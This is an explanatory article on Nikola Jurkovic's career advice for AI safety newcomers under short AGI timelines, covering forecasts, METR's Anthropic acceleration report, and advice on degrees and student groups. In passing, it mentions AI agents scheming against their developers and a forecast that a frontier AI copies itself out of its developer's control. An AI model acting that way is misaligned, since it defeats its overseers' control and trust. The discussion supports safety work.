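# Nikola Jurkovic's career advice for people entering AI safety under short timelines

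## Who Nikola Jurkovic is and the forecasts behind the advice

Nikola Jurkovic is an AI safety researcher and forecaster who publishes career advice for students and newcomers to the field. AI safety researchers try to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes, including humans losing control of AI systems. Jurkovic bases the advice on an expectation that AI will match people at nearly all computer work within a few years. The first post, in December 2024, was about planning for a three-year horizon, and reflections on college followed in 2025. The advice changed in autumn 2026, when Jurkovic urged many people to work for a slowdown of AI development within a year.

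Jurkovic works at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. METR's staff page, *Nikola Jurkovic*, lists them as a Member of Technical Staff who runs evaluations and works on threat modelling (working out how an AI system could cause serious harm) and forecasting. They also contributed to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which METR published on 20 November 2026.

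Jurkovic has a degree from Harvard in Artificial Intelligence and Society. As a student they spent much of their time doing supervised safety research, working part-time in the field and organising other students. By the time they graduated, more than 100 students in Boston were considering AI safety work. They later wrote a post on common mistakes in running AI safety student groups. In replies to readers, Jurkovic argued that a reading group should read during the meeting, since undergraduates rarely do it beforehand, and should not assign much more than an hour of reading a week. They have also led several small workshops on what to do if advanced AI is close, and co-led a wargame in which participants role-played that situation. The 2024 post draws on about 50 workshop participants, though Jurkovic describes the thoughts in it as mostly their own.

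### Why a date changes a career

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. In 2024, Jurkovic defined it as an AI system able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. Superintelligence (ASI) means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. A timeline is a forecast of when either will arrive, and a short timeline is one that predicts arrival within a few years. Forecasters usually quote a median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance it will have arrived.

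Jurkovic doesn't think the choice of definition matters much. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they expect progress to speed up so much that AI will meet every other definition soon afterwards, unless a coordinated slowdown or a catastrophe prevents this. People who reject this claim about how research works tend to forecast much later dates.

*Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), which Jurkovic posted under the name Nikola, connects the forecasts to careers through the premise that the only work that matters is work that has to be finished before AGI, because AGI can do the rest. Someone who needs two years of training before they can contribute would have 18 working years left if AGI is 20 years off, one if it is three years off, and none if it is thirteen months off. But if thirteen months is the median forecast, half of the probability is on later dates, so the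 training might still be useful. How likely that is depends on how widely the forecast is spread, which can't be determined from the median alone.

### The record of forecasts

| When Jurkovic made the forecast | Milestone | Median | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year at Harvard | AGI | 20 years away | none |
| Final year at Harvard | AGI | 3 years away | none |
| December 2024 post | AGI (95% of 2022's remote work) | end of 2027 | none |
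| Comments under that post | Superintelligence, as the forecasting site Metaculus defines it | mid-2029 | allows for treaties, pauses, sabotage and war |
| 2025, after graduating | AGI | 5 years away | none |
| 12 February 2026 | AGI | end of 2029 | none |
| 13 November 2026 | Superintelligence | "perhaps" early 2028 | no slowdown |
| 17 November 2026 | AGI | around the end of 2027 | no deliberate slowdown |

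Jurkovic explained the February 2026 revision in an edit to the 2024 post. They said their numerical predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish, and the capabilities that arrived had changed the pace of AI progress and adoption less than they expected. Nine months later they moved the date back again, mainly because of METR's report on research at Anthropic.

The November edit describes this as a return to roughly the original three-year timeline. The calendar date is the same, but the time left had fallen from three years in December 2024 to about thirteen months in November 2026. Someone who chose a course of study based on the February figure was planning on nearly four years, and by November the forecast left a little over one.

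The two superintelligence dates are hard to compare because only the later one accounts for slowdowns. The mid-2029 median was later than Jurkovic's AGI date largely because it allowed for events, such as treaties and wars, that would slow development. Jurkovic gave the early 2028 median, which leaves these out, in the November post. The same post argues for a slowdown, so its date is best read as a forecast of what happens if that advice isn't followed. In another comment, Jurkovic put the start of "crunch time" in late 2026 and gave a more than 50% chance that companies would race ahead and start a loop of AI self-improvement within three years, and a more than 20% chance of a sane global agreement.

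### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

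The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it allows a wider range and would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate.

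Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two possible explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration is an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case more of the acceleration is real.

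Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The cause of the speedup matters more to Jurkovic's argument than its size. Extra compute can speed up progress for a while, but a speedup that comes from AI doing AI research could lead to further speedups. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Its reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI are redacted.

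Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report and did not see the unredacted version, worked out what a doubling would require of the researchers themselves. The steps in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, go roughly like this:

- Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to carry the whole speedup, so they must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. (That range fits a past in which algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of the growth.) Allowing for doubt about the speedup and AI's share of it, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
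- Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own labour. In a simple model where the two count equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speedup: 4 to 9 times.
- The easy ideas run out faster when research goes faster. After several months of this, the labour boost needed today might be about 10 times.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about 12 times from internal models. These self-reports are weak evidence, and the calculation assumes that METR's doubling is correct and that AI caused it. If both hold, AI already does much of what Jurkovic's definition of AGI was meant to anticipate, at least inside one company.

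The comparison with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, comes from the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to imply that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be (80% of a 0.9 increase is about 0.7), which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of reaching that pace by November 2026 was less than 4%. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who discussed the results with Cotra, had also expected a much smaller speedup this year, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

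All of the AI Futures forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. They mean a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which is consistent with Jurkovic's median for a somewhat easier milestone.

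This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Jurkovic and the AI Futures forecasters each named the same METR report as their biggest single reason to update, so an error in it would skew both forecasts. METR is also Jurkovic's employer. Some evidence comes from elsewhere, though it depends on Anthropic's account of itself. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated and reached late 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while staff reports of their own speedup pointed to mid-2028.

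Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and already held short timelines, changed his forecast less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. On this view, a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, but also if it fails when the crucial events come later. Anyone planning their life around Jurkovic's median would therefore need a plan that still works if those events come later than that.

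### Bets and rival forecasts

Under the 2024 post, a commenter who wanted to raise money for animal welfare offered to bet against superintelligence by the end of 2027, if that was Jurkovic's median year. Jurkovic replied that their median was mid-2029. The commenter then suggested a bet that would resolve in mid-2029, and mentioned an argument that people with such views would do better to borrow from a bank. Jurkovic declined the bet "for now", unsure that it made sense when nobody knows whether people will be alive after superintelligence, what money will be worth, or whether anyone will honour property rights and agreements. They also thought people in AI safety should probably stay out of debt, which can count against a security clearance.

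The commenter then proposed a bet of $10,000 in January 2025 dollars. Jurkovic would win if the Metaculus question on superintelligence resolved with a date by the end of 2029, and the commenter would win otherwise. The commenter was also willing to move the deadline to compensate for the risk that Jurkovic would win but never be paid.

Jurkovic's reason for declining the bet is sound within limits. Let *q* be the probability that superintelligence arrives before the deadline, and *v* the value of a dollar afterwards compared with a dollar in a world without it. At equal stakes, the bet favours someone betting on superintelligence only if *qv* is greater than 1 − *q*. If *q* is one half, a dollar would have to be worth more after superintelligence than without it. If a dollar were worth half as much, *q* would have to exceed two thirds. A later deadline raises *q*, so the commenter's offer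 to move it was a fair answer, though it would not help someone who thinks *v* is close to zero.

Jurkovic declined the bet but has since published probabilities for events before 1 July 2027, including 60% for the costliest cyberattack in history and 25% for public reports that a near-frontier AI had copied itself out of its developer's control without human instruction. They said they would be happy for people to score these forecasts.

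People who have studied the question closely have disagreed by decades. *AI Timelines*, an older discussion, brought together Cotra, Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch, and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI and now of the AI Futures Project. Each gave a median estimate of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, a milestone close to what Jurkovic means by AGI. All three had spent at least hundreds of hours on the problem, but Erdil's median was 40 years away, Cotra's 13 and Kokotajlo's 4. A degree or a slow apprenticeship makes good sense on Erdil's timeline but could use up most of the time left on Kokotajlo's.

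Recent evidence favours the earlier forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

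This weakens the case for deferring to the average forecaster, but it doesn't count in Jurkovic's favour. Jurkovic's own 2025 predictions missed in the opposite direction, as did those of the AI company leaders, whom Todd found slightly too optimistic. Most of what Todd scored was also benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters had expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now, and they were right.

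## December 2024: how to plan a career if AGI is three years away

In the December 2024 post, Jurkovic assumed, without arguing for it, that AGI was three years away. They sketched how those years might go and asked what someone should do if the sketch was roughly right.

### A turning point at the start of 2027

In Jurkovic's scenario, humans still do most of the research at AGI companies in 2025 and 2026, while AI assistants take over more and more of the coding. By the end of 2026, the companies' staff are alarmed and expect AGI within two years. The US government realises that national power will depend on AI and imposes oversight close to nationalisation. Progress doesn't slow, because other nuclear powers are racing too.

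From 2027, AI agents do most of the work. Company leaders mainly decide how to divide millions of agents among safety, commercial products, military uses and further AI research, and human employees help when the agents get stuck. AGI arrives by the end of 2027. A year later, humans can no longer contribute to the technical research.

So a newcomer reading the post had about two years in which their own technical work would matter. Jurkovic thought humanity's main priority for those years was finding safe ways to hand research over to AI agents, because the agents would do the later safety work. Researchers also needed ways to tell whether their safeguards would stop large numbers of agents from scheming (secretly working against their developers), and arrangements for pausing if nobody could show that the safeguards would work. After the handover, humans would still choose the broad research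 plan and decide how many resources went to safety. Jurkovic thought it might matter a great deal whether a company gave safety 0.1% of its computing power or 25%.

### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores about 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs | June 2025 | Missed narrowly: the best scores were roughly 73% to 80% |
| AI assistants competently do most two-hour software tasks | End of 2025 | True of test tasks, doubtful for messier work |
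| AI agents competently do multi-day coding tasks | End of 2026 | Close: agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more |
| The US government locks down the AGI companies | Late 2026 | Had not happened by early December |

The second prediction is the hardest to score. In METR's tests, the strongest model at the end of 2025 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person around five hours, but it reached 80% only on tasks of well under an hour. Its success rate on two-hour tasks was therefore between 50% and 80%, which is enough to meet the prediction's standard of "most". But real projects are less tidy than test tasks. One programmer who reviewed the post said the best tools still regularly made mistakes in complex, low-level code.

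In a February 2026 edit to the post, Jurkovic called the numerical predictions for 2025 "a bit too bullish". Jurkovic was more positive in a review of the post, calling the predictions "pretty calibrated" while listing overestimates of public attention and of scores on three benchmarks, including FrontierMath. Both assessments can be right if the misses were small, and the FrontierMath prediction was probably off by a matter of months, given how quickly scores rose in 2026. The larger error, which Jurkovic also admitted in the February edit, was about real-world consequences. Jurkovic had warned in the original post that even accurate benchmark predictions would be weak evidence for a three-year timeline, because the gap between benchmark results and real-world effects is so large.

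The lockdown is the prediction that has most clearly failed. One reader asked why an administration that favoured deregulation would nationalise a company such as OpenAI. Another answered that governments take control when things get dangerous, and that officials might only need to ask politely, since companies would know they could be compelled. So far the first reader has been right. In November 2026 Jurkovic was recommending ways to slow the companies down without government involvement.

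This affects the career advice because Jurkovic expected national security rules to cut outside researchers off from what happens inside the companies. METR, an outside body, did get access to Anthropic in 2026, but Anthropic's redactions show a gap between public and private knowledge even without such rules.

### Getting to where the decisions are

If a few organisations will make the important decisions, it matters a lot whether you work at one of them. Jurkovic listed the players they thought would matter: the leaders of AGI companies, safety researchers, the US government, companies that have fallen behind in the race, and bad actors who might steal or misuse the AI. They pointed out that "The AI Safety Community" was not on the list, because outsiders without much capital would have little leverage. When a reader asked what someone with $5 million should do, Jurkovic clarified that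 capital includes reputation and expertise as well as money.

The omission is limited, because the list includes outside safety researchers, and it includes think tanks, respected scientists and the public as sources of pressure on the government. On the day of the post, Jurkovic also told a reader that policy work was "high leverage" and could absorb many more people. Jurkovic denied only that belonging to the community gives anyone influence. On this view, influence comes from a job, the trust of officials, or research that a company uses.

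Jurkovic therefore first recommended deciding who you want to hire you and working out what you still lack. In a more recent comment, they applied the same reasoning to where people live. Many people tell Jurkovic they don't want to move to the San Francisco Bay Area or Washington, and Jurkovic suggests treating 2027 and 2028 there as a long work trip. But they add that someone willing to do this only once might wait until the timing is clearer, and someone who thinks they will probably die within a year might prefer to be with the people they love.

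Jurkovic also told readers to "speedrun everything". Anyone planning to do one thing so that they can do another later should, on this advice, try doing the later thing now. Jurkovic's example is someone who wants to spend a year at an irrelevant machine learning company to get the credentials for a job at an AGI company. With two useful years left, that would use up half of them. Applying directly takes a few days, and a rejection may show what is missing. The advice is most useful to people who are already nearly qualified. Those who can't yet do the work still have to learn it, though they can look for ways to learn it faster.

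### A rule for outside researchers

Jurkovic told researchers outside the companies to multiply the importance of a research direction by the probability that a company will implement it. As a rough test, Jurkovic suggested asking whether employees would share the work on their company's Slack.

For example, a hypothetical project with an importance of 10 but only a 5% chance of adoption scores 0.5. Another with an importance of 3 and a 40% chance scores 1.2, more than twice as much. The first project would need a 12% chance of adoption to match that score. A researcher might achieve this by talking to the company's engineers before starting, or by writing code that works with their systems.

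The rule leaves out whether the work would have been done anyway. Companies are most likely to adopt work that fits their existing plans, which is also the work their own staff are most likely to do. Suppose there is a 70% chance that staff would have done the second project themselves and no chance that they would have done the first. The second then scores 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is lower than the first. The rule also doesn't count the value of research that helps a regulator or persuades the public, unless "adoption" covers those uses too.

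Jurkovic also put a deadline on the rule. They thought outside researchers were unlikely to have any real influence once the government had locked down the companies, so the probability in the formula would fall towards zero however good the work was. In the recent comments, with no lockdown in place, they gave automation as the reason for urgency. Jurkovic advised researchers to treat a project that takes several months as probably one of the last they will do before AI can do that kind of work.

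### Planning, clearance and health

Several of the other recommendations prepare people for the expected change in 2027. Jurkovic advised making separate plans for the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027, because a role that makes sense while humans do the research may not exist once AI agents do it.

They also told readers to become someone decision-makers would think to call. In the scenario, the political will to take control of the companies appears suddenly in 2025 or 2026. If no good plans exist by then, people without the relevant expertise will write plans in a hurry, and if officials don't know any safety experts, they will appoint someone else. Someone preparing for this would publish their thinking and get to know officials before the crisis. One commenter thought the post skipped the prior question of how to keep a nationalised AGI project out of the hands of bad people. Another replied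 that some form of government control was coming anyway, so advocates could affect only the timing.

The advice on security clearances depends most directly on the lockdown. Jurkovic expected the government to require clearances for research inside the companies, so he told readers to avoid drugs, debt and "shady people", and to cut down on unnecessary foreign contacts. Staying out of debt is sensible in any case, but giving up foreign contacts is a sacrifice, especially for someone whose work involves international cooperation. The United States also normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, so the advice would have had little benefit for many readers outside the country even if the lockdown had happened.

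Jurkovic added a section on adaptability after a commenter recommended preparing spiritually. The commenter suggested imagining several possible futures in advance, so that events feel like something you have already thought about and cause less panic. They also warned against working many more hours or neglecting health, because people will need good judgement deep into the period when AI progress speeds up. People therefore need much the same habits on a three-year timeline as on a ten-year one.

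One commenter challenged the principle that only work needed before AGI matters. They argued that several competing AGIs might exist, and that research done now could help a well-behaved one build well-behaved successors before a rival built something more capable. They also pointed out that saving lives today is still valuable, because AGI might make medicine far cheaper but can't help someone who has already died. The second point is hard to answer if the principle covers everything a person might do with their life, but it is weaker if the principle only ranks AI safety projects. In that case, the first point depends on whether early AGIs could do the research in time.

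### Can one person make a difference?

A reader called huw asked why anyone would feel they had agency if AGI was so close. In huw's view, either the outcome was already settled or one person could shift it by at most 0.1%, which was meaningless when the outcome is either extinction or survival.

Jurkovic replied that the outcome was not settled, because advocacy had barely started and many research areas could benefit from more effort. They conceded that a short timeline might make the problem less tractable, but said it also makes the problem more neglected, so each new person adds a larger share of the total effort. They also said that the risk of extinction makes a small shift in the odds more valuable.

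The last part of the reply is convincing. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives in expectation. Jurkovic claimed only that working on AI safety saves thousands, which would require cutting that probability by about one in a million.

The argument from neglectedness depends partly on whether the field would grow over a longer timeline. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people work on AI safety. They put in 3,000 years of work over three years and 20,000 over 20 years, so one extra year of work is a much larger share of the total on the short timeline. But if the field stays the same size, someone who works for the whole period does a thousandth of the work on either timeline. The field would probably grow over 20 years, since new people would have time to join, and in that case a short timeline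 does increase a person's share. Even then, a larger share is worth little if the effort as a whole can't succeed in three years.

### Investing or donating

Jurkovic advised readers to "invest accordingly", because some investments do much better if AGI comes soon, and the money could then pay for urgent opportunities to influence events. One commenter recommended options on shares in the AI chip maker Nvidia, which would pay off only if the price rose enormously. Another objected that the money would do more good at groups trying to slow AI down, such as PauseAI, even for a purely selfish investor, who also wants to survive.

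One commenter in the thread defended investing part of a charitable budget and donating the larger sum later, provided the investor had a system to make sure the donation happened. The commenter said that investing less than $10 million would have a negligible effect on the speed of AI development. Jurkovic told the reader with $5 million that investing can increase the amount available to give, but that the chance to give usefully may disappear after superintelligence. Jurkovic added that small donors could fund projects that large funders systematically avoid.

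The better option depends on how quickly donation opportunities get worse. If an investment triples, waiting makes sense only if a dollar will do at least a third as much good later as it does now. Campaigns need time to recruit people and build relationships with officials, so money probably helps them most early on. Jurkovic has recently said that anyone who wants a major slowdown has to lay the foundations now, which supports giving early. This favours donating to slowdown groups first, at least for someone who thinks those groups are effective, and keeping some money for emergencies.

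### Planning for more than one date

Other writers have questioned planning around a forecast at all, though not in reply to Jurkovic. The leader of PauseAI US argued that people should choose work that is useful on any timeline. The leader had seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029 to look for something faster, and end up with something worse. But they acknowledged that planning an individual career, the purpose of Jurkovic's post, is one of the better reasons to think about timelines.

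In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% chance that it arrives between three and 100 years from now. Even forecasters known for short timelines spread their estimates widely. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. Ord concludes that slow work, such as founding a research field or writing a book, can still be worth starting. A book takes about five years to have much impact, and he sees only a one in five chance that transformative AI will come sooner.

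Suppose a quick project is worth 1 whenever AGI arrives, and a slow one is worth 3 but only if AGI is more than five years away. The slow project is better if the chance of AGI taking that long is above one in three. A median of three years doesn't settle the choice, because it is compatible with a 10% chance or a 45% chance. One reason to favour the quick project is that the world will be least prepared if AGI comes early. Ord accepts this, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have favoured quick projects too much.

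Jurkovic acknowledged in 2024 that some work is useful only if timelines are long, and said people should value it less than they would if AGI were 20 years away. When their median forecast for AGI later moved to the end of 2029, Jurkovic still endorsed the recommended actions. One reviewer, who rejected the short timeline, called the post "fairly sane & sober" given its premise. Applying directly for the job you want and looking after your health make sense no matter when AGI arrives. Putting off everything that AGI could do later is much riskier, because you lose more with each year that AGI doesn't arrive.

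## 2025: courses, degrees and whether to drop out

In 2025 Jurkovic published an essay about being a Harvard student while expecting AGI within a few years. It probably appeared late in the year, because one reader who replied had just received a degree on 12 November. Jurkovic advised students to stay until they had something better to leave for, and to spend as little time as possible on coursework in the meantime. This may seem to conflict with the 2024 advice to skip stepping stones, since a degree is the longest one most people take on the way to a job.

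### What a course costs

Most students expect to work for about 40 years. Jurkovic agreed that a science student with a career that long should take a broad range of difficult courses, since the student has decades to use the knowledge and it is hard to know in advance which parts will be useful. But Jurkovic argued that for someone who expects to work for less than ten years, each difficult course takes up "entire percentage points" of their remaining productive thinking time.

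Suppose someone works 2,000 hours a year, and a hard course takes 15 hours a week for 14 weeks, or 210 hours.

| Working time left | Hours left | Share the course takes | Gain in value needed in every remaining hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 80,000 | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| 10 years | 20,000 | 1.05% | 1.06% |
| 3 years | 6,000 | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| 13 months | 2,167 | 9.7% | 10.7% |

Over three years, the course leaves 5,790 of the original 6,000 hours, so it must make each remaining hour about 3.6% more valuable to make up for the lost time. The 13-month row matches the forecast Jurkovic gave in November 2026, well after the essay.

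So Jurkovic's phrase is accurate for a demanding course and a career of ten years or less. The course may still be worthwhile, because 3.6% is a small improvement to require from a skill that someone uses every day. If they use it in only a tenth of their working hours, though, it has to make those hours about 36% more valuable. This roughly fits the choices of Jurkovic, who thought linear algebra and introductory statistics were obviously useful but avoided time-consuming classes such as operating systems and theoretical statistics.

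The calculation also assumes that an hour of a student's time is worth as much as an hour of their later work. If it is worth half as much, the three-year bar falls to 1.8%. A student with nothing useful to do with the 210 hours loses very little by taking the course. Jurkovic filled the time with research supervised by graduate students, part-time work and organising.

### How Jurkovic got through Harvard

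The choice of major matters more than any single course. Eight required courses of 210 hours each would take 2% of a 40-year career but 28% of a three-year one. Jurkovic chose a major mainly for how much time it would leave for safety research. They ruled out computer science and statistics because both had several demanding requirements that seemed irrelevant to that work. Instead, they designed their own major through a Harvard department that allows this, and estimate that it gave them hundreds of extra hours for AI safety. At another university they would probably have chosen applied mathematics, which looks credible to employers without taking too much time, or perhaps computer science.

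As a second-year student, Jurkovic had already told a prospective applicant that Harvard's computer science classes were behind on modern machine learning, so students had to teach themselves, ideally with friends. Jurkovic added that students could earn credit for studying AI safety independently, and had needed only a few sentences about relevant experience to get into classes without the formal prerequisites. Most required general courses could be made fun or nearly effortless, and one was partly about AI safety.

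Looking back, Jurkovic thinks they overcorrected "by a bit". Their current work sometimes needs a lot of statistics, and they regret not taking somewhat more advanced courses in it. They still think their other choices were close to optimal.

Jurkovic's regret is weak evidence against the general argument. Students need a broad education partly because they can't predict what they will use, and a short career only reduces that uncertainty. Jurkovic knew which field they wanted to enter and still misjudged one of its main tools. Their forecast also shortened later. In their first year, their median for AGI was 20 years away, so a 210-hour course would have taken up about half a percent of their remaining working time. A student whose forecast might shorten like that has a reason to take the most useful hard courses early.

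Jurkovic would probably have dropped out by their third year if they had been American, but as an international student they needed a degree to stay in the United States and work on AI safety there. This gave them a reason to pass classes that didn't interest them, since failing would have made that work harder to do. Thinking of the classes this way kept them sane when they were spending one hour preparing to help prevent a catastrophe and the next on homework for a class they considered useless.

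### "Drop out to do what?"

Jurkovic counted about ten students in Boston who had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI in the previous three years, and expected many more to follow. When friends asked whether they should do the same, Jurkovic asked what they would do instead. Jurkovic was enthusiastic about leaving for a full-time role in AI safety, and also favoured leaving for MATS or Astra, fellowship programs that place newcomers with experienced safety researchers. They hesitated to recommend leaving to study alone and look for a job.

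Jurkovic called school "a great waiting room", where students can study on their own and apply for jobs without a gap on their CV. Dropping out frees only the hours spent on coursework, unless the student has a job offer and can start working full time.

Dropping out may free only a few hours a week. In *arguments for and against me dropping out*, written independently of Jurkovic, a student in Atlanta treats engagement with university as a scale instead of a yes-or-no choice. The student estimated their engagement at about 65% in their first semester and 40% in their second, and planned to reduce it to 15% in the next by taking roughly one class. If full engagement means 40 hours a week, dropping out at 15% would free only six hours.

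The student answered that exams and compulsory sessions interrupt other projects even when the load is light, and that living in Atlanta keeps them away from Berkeley and Washington, where much of the AI safety community works. Location is the stronger reason, because taking fewer classes can't fix it. A commenter suggested switching to an easier major that would take perhaps 15 hours a week and staying in the degree in case timelines turn out to be longer, which is close to what Jurkovic did.

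Staying enrolled while applying elsewhere may mean paying high tuition, and Jurkovic's rule has no cutoff after which someone who keeps getting rejected should try something else. A leave of absence avoids part of the problem, since a student who finds nothing can go back.

### The shorter version in the press

*Forbes* quoted Jurkovic in August 2025 in an article about students leaving university because of AI. Jurkovic said that if AI is about to automate your career by the end of the decade, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career". Jurkovic thought AGI was maybe four years away and full automation of the economy maybe five or six. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* repeated the quotation on the website Futurism.

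This is true only of a student who would otherwise be working full-time and who gets nothing useful done at college. Jurkovic doesn't fit that description, having spent much of college on research and organising. The case for leaving sounds much stronger if you ignore what the student would do instead.

The student in the headline, Alice Blair, started at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and doesn't plan to return. Jurkovic had jobs like hers in mind, but her stated reason for leaving differs from his argument, which is about losing the chance to contribute. His argument would apply even to someone who expected to survive.

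Landymore contrasted both students with experts who doubted that AGI was near and thought progress was stalling. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, told *Forbes* that AGI within five years was "extremely unlikely" because problems such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and reasoning errors remained unsolved. He also considered extinction far-fetched. AI systems instead improved enormously over the following year, most visibly in mathematics. Marcus's forecast runs until August 2030, so it could still prove right. In that case, a student who left without a job in 2025 would have given up a degree for very little.

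### Finding other students and keeping them

Jurkovic's strongest recommendation to students was to find others who want AGI to go well and stick together. When Jurkovic arrived on campus, few people there took AGI seriously, and Jurkovic suspects this is still true at most universities. Friends who took it seriously made the situation easier to bear and pushed each other to apply for things. Jurkovic once sent a friend a quick message telling them to apply to MATS, and counts those ten seconds among the most impactful of their own life.

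An application takes a few hours and can change a career, so a nudge to apply is plausibly worth a lot. But the evidence comes from one unusually successful circle at Harvard and MIT, and Jurkovic, who calls it arguably the most successful in the world, helped to organise it. A Canadian graduate who replied to the essay had joined their university's AI club hoping to interest people in safety, but found that most members saw machine learning as a career skill and had already made up their minds. They wished they had spent the time promoting PauseAI. An existing AI club may be the wrong place to look for the people Jurkovic describes.

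Madeleine L (2026) came to a similar conclusion about working with other people. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* collects suggestions, mostly from one-to-one conversations at a conference in Oxford, and sums them up as "Do things. Ideally with other people." Newcomers need to revise their views quickly, which is easier when other people can challenge those views.

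Jurkovic's post on common mistakes, which probably dates from autumn 2026, advises AI safety reading groups to read during meetings. One reader objected that having to read beforehand motivates people to do it. Jurkovic replied that reading in front of others is a stronger motivator. It also means that everyone knows everyone else has read the text, which advance reading can't guarantee. The same reader pointed out that reading during meetings wastes the time of people who have already read the text. Jurkovic agreed, but said such people are rare in these groups.

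The Harvard group had reached a similar view early on. According to *announcing the harvard ai safety team*, silent reading followed by discussion was so productive that guest lectures, though fun, weren't necessary. The lectures mostly helped new members see that safety researchers exist. The organiser gave much of the credit to small things, such as messaging most members before most meetings and serving good food.

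Jurkovic's advice to group people by knowledge and age met more resistance. One reader argued that anyone who understood the text must have looked up the concepts they didn't know, and that experienced people wouldn't come to discuss an introductory text. Jurkovic answered that a machine learning researcher will understand a paper far better than an undergraduate, even if both feel they understood it, and added that most graduate students strongly prefer not to be surrounded by undergraduates. That is a practical argument about who keeps coming back, based on Jurkovic's conversations with graduate students and on watching which events they attended. The advice suits large universities best, because a group of six is too small to split by age.

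Jurkovic was less sure about online groups. They said BlueDot, which runs online AI safety courses, had long run high-quality reading groups, but they didn't know how it makes sure people do the reading. People who join such courses may be more committed than those who casually join a student group. Jurkovic recommended keeping cameras on so that people can see the others are paying attention. The advice on groups has spread beyond Boston through the Centre for Effective Altruism, which adapted some of Jurkovic's articles for its guide for AI safety organisers.

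### The case for longer study

Vladimir Nesov, replying to the college essay, questioned the idea that short timelines make difficult study a waste. Nesov thought this depends on how much more useful someone's rare outstanding work is than their typical work. For some people, the best plan might be to maximise the chance of an occasional exceptional result, even if that means spending half their time on obscure theory of uncertain relevance, and college wouldn't offer nearly enough of that theory.

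By the figures above, half of a three-year career is 3,000 hours. If a breakthrough were worth 20,000 ordinary hours, studying would have to raise the chance of one by more than 15 percentage points to be worth the time. That is a large increase to expect from theory that may turn out to be irrelevant, particularly since the breakthrough has to come within the same three years. Nesov's argument is strongest for someone with exceptional talent or a longer horizon, and Nesov did make it conditional on talent.

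Most of the other disagreement comes from people who were not answering Jurkovic. In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI*, Kuperman (2025) asked how an undergraduate due to finish in 2028 should plan, given that forecasters on the prediction site Manifold put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 48%. One commenter strongly discouraged almost anyone who wants a high-impact career from dropping out without an excellent alternative, and added that AI might make degrees more valuable as signals of ability. Employers often set applicants a test task, but the results no longer show who is better if AI helps everyone do it well. Signals of ability matter even on a short timeline, because a newcomer still has to persuade someone to hire them.

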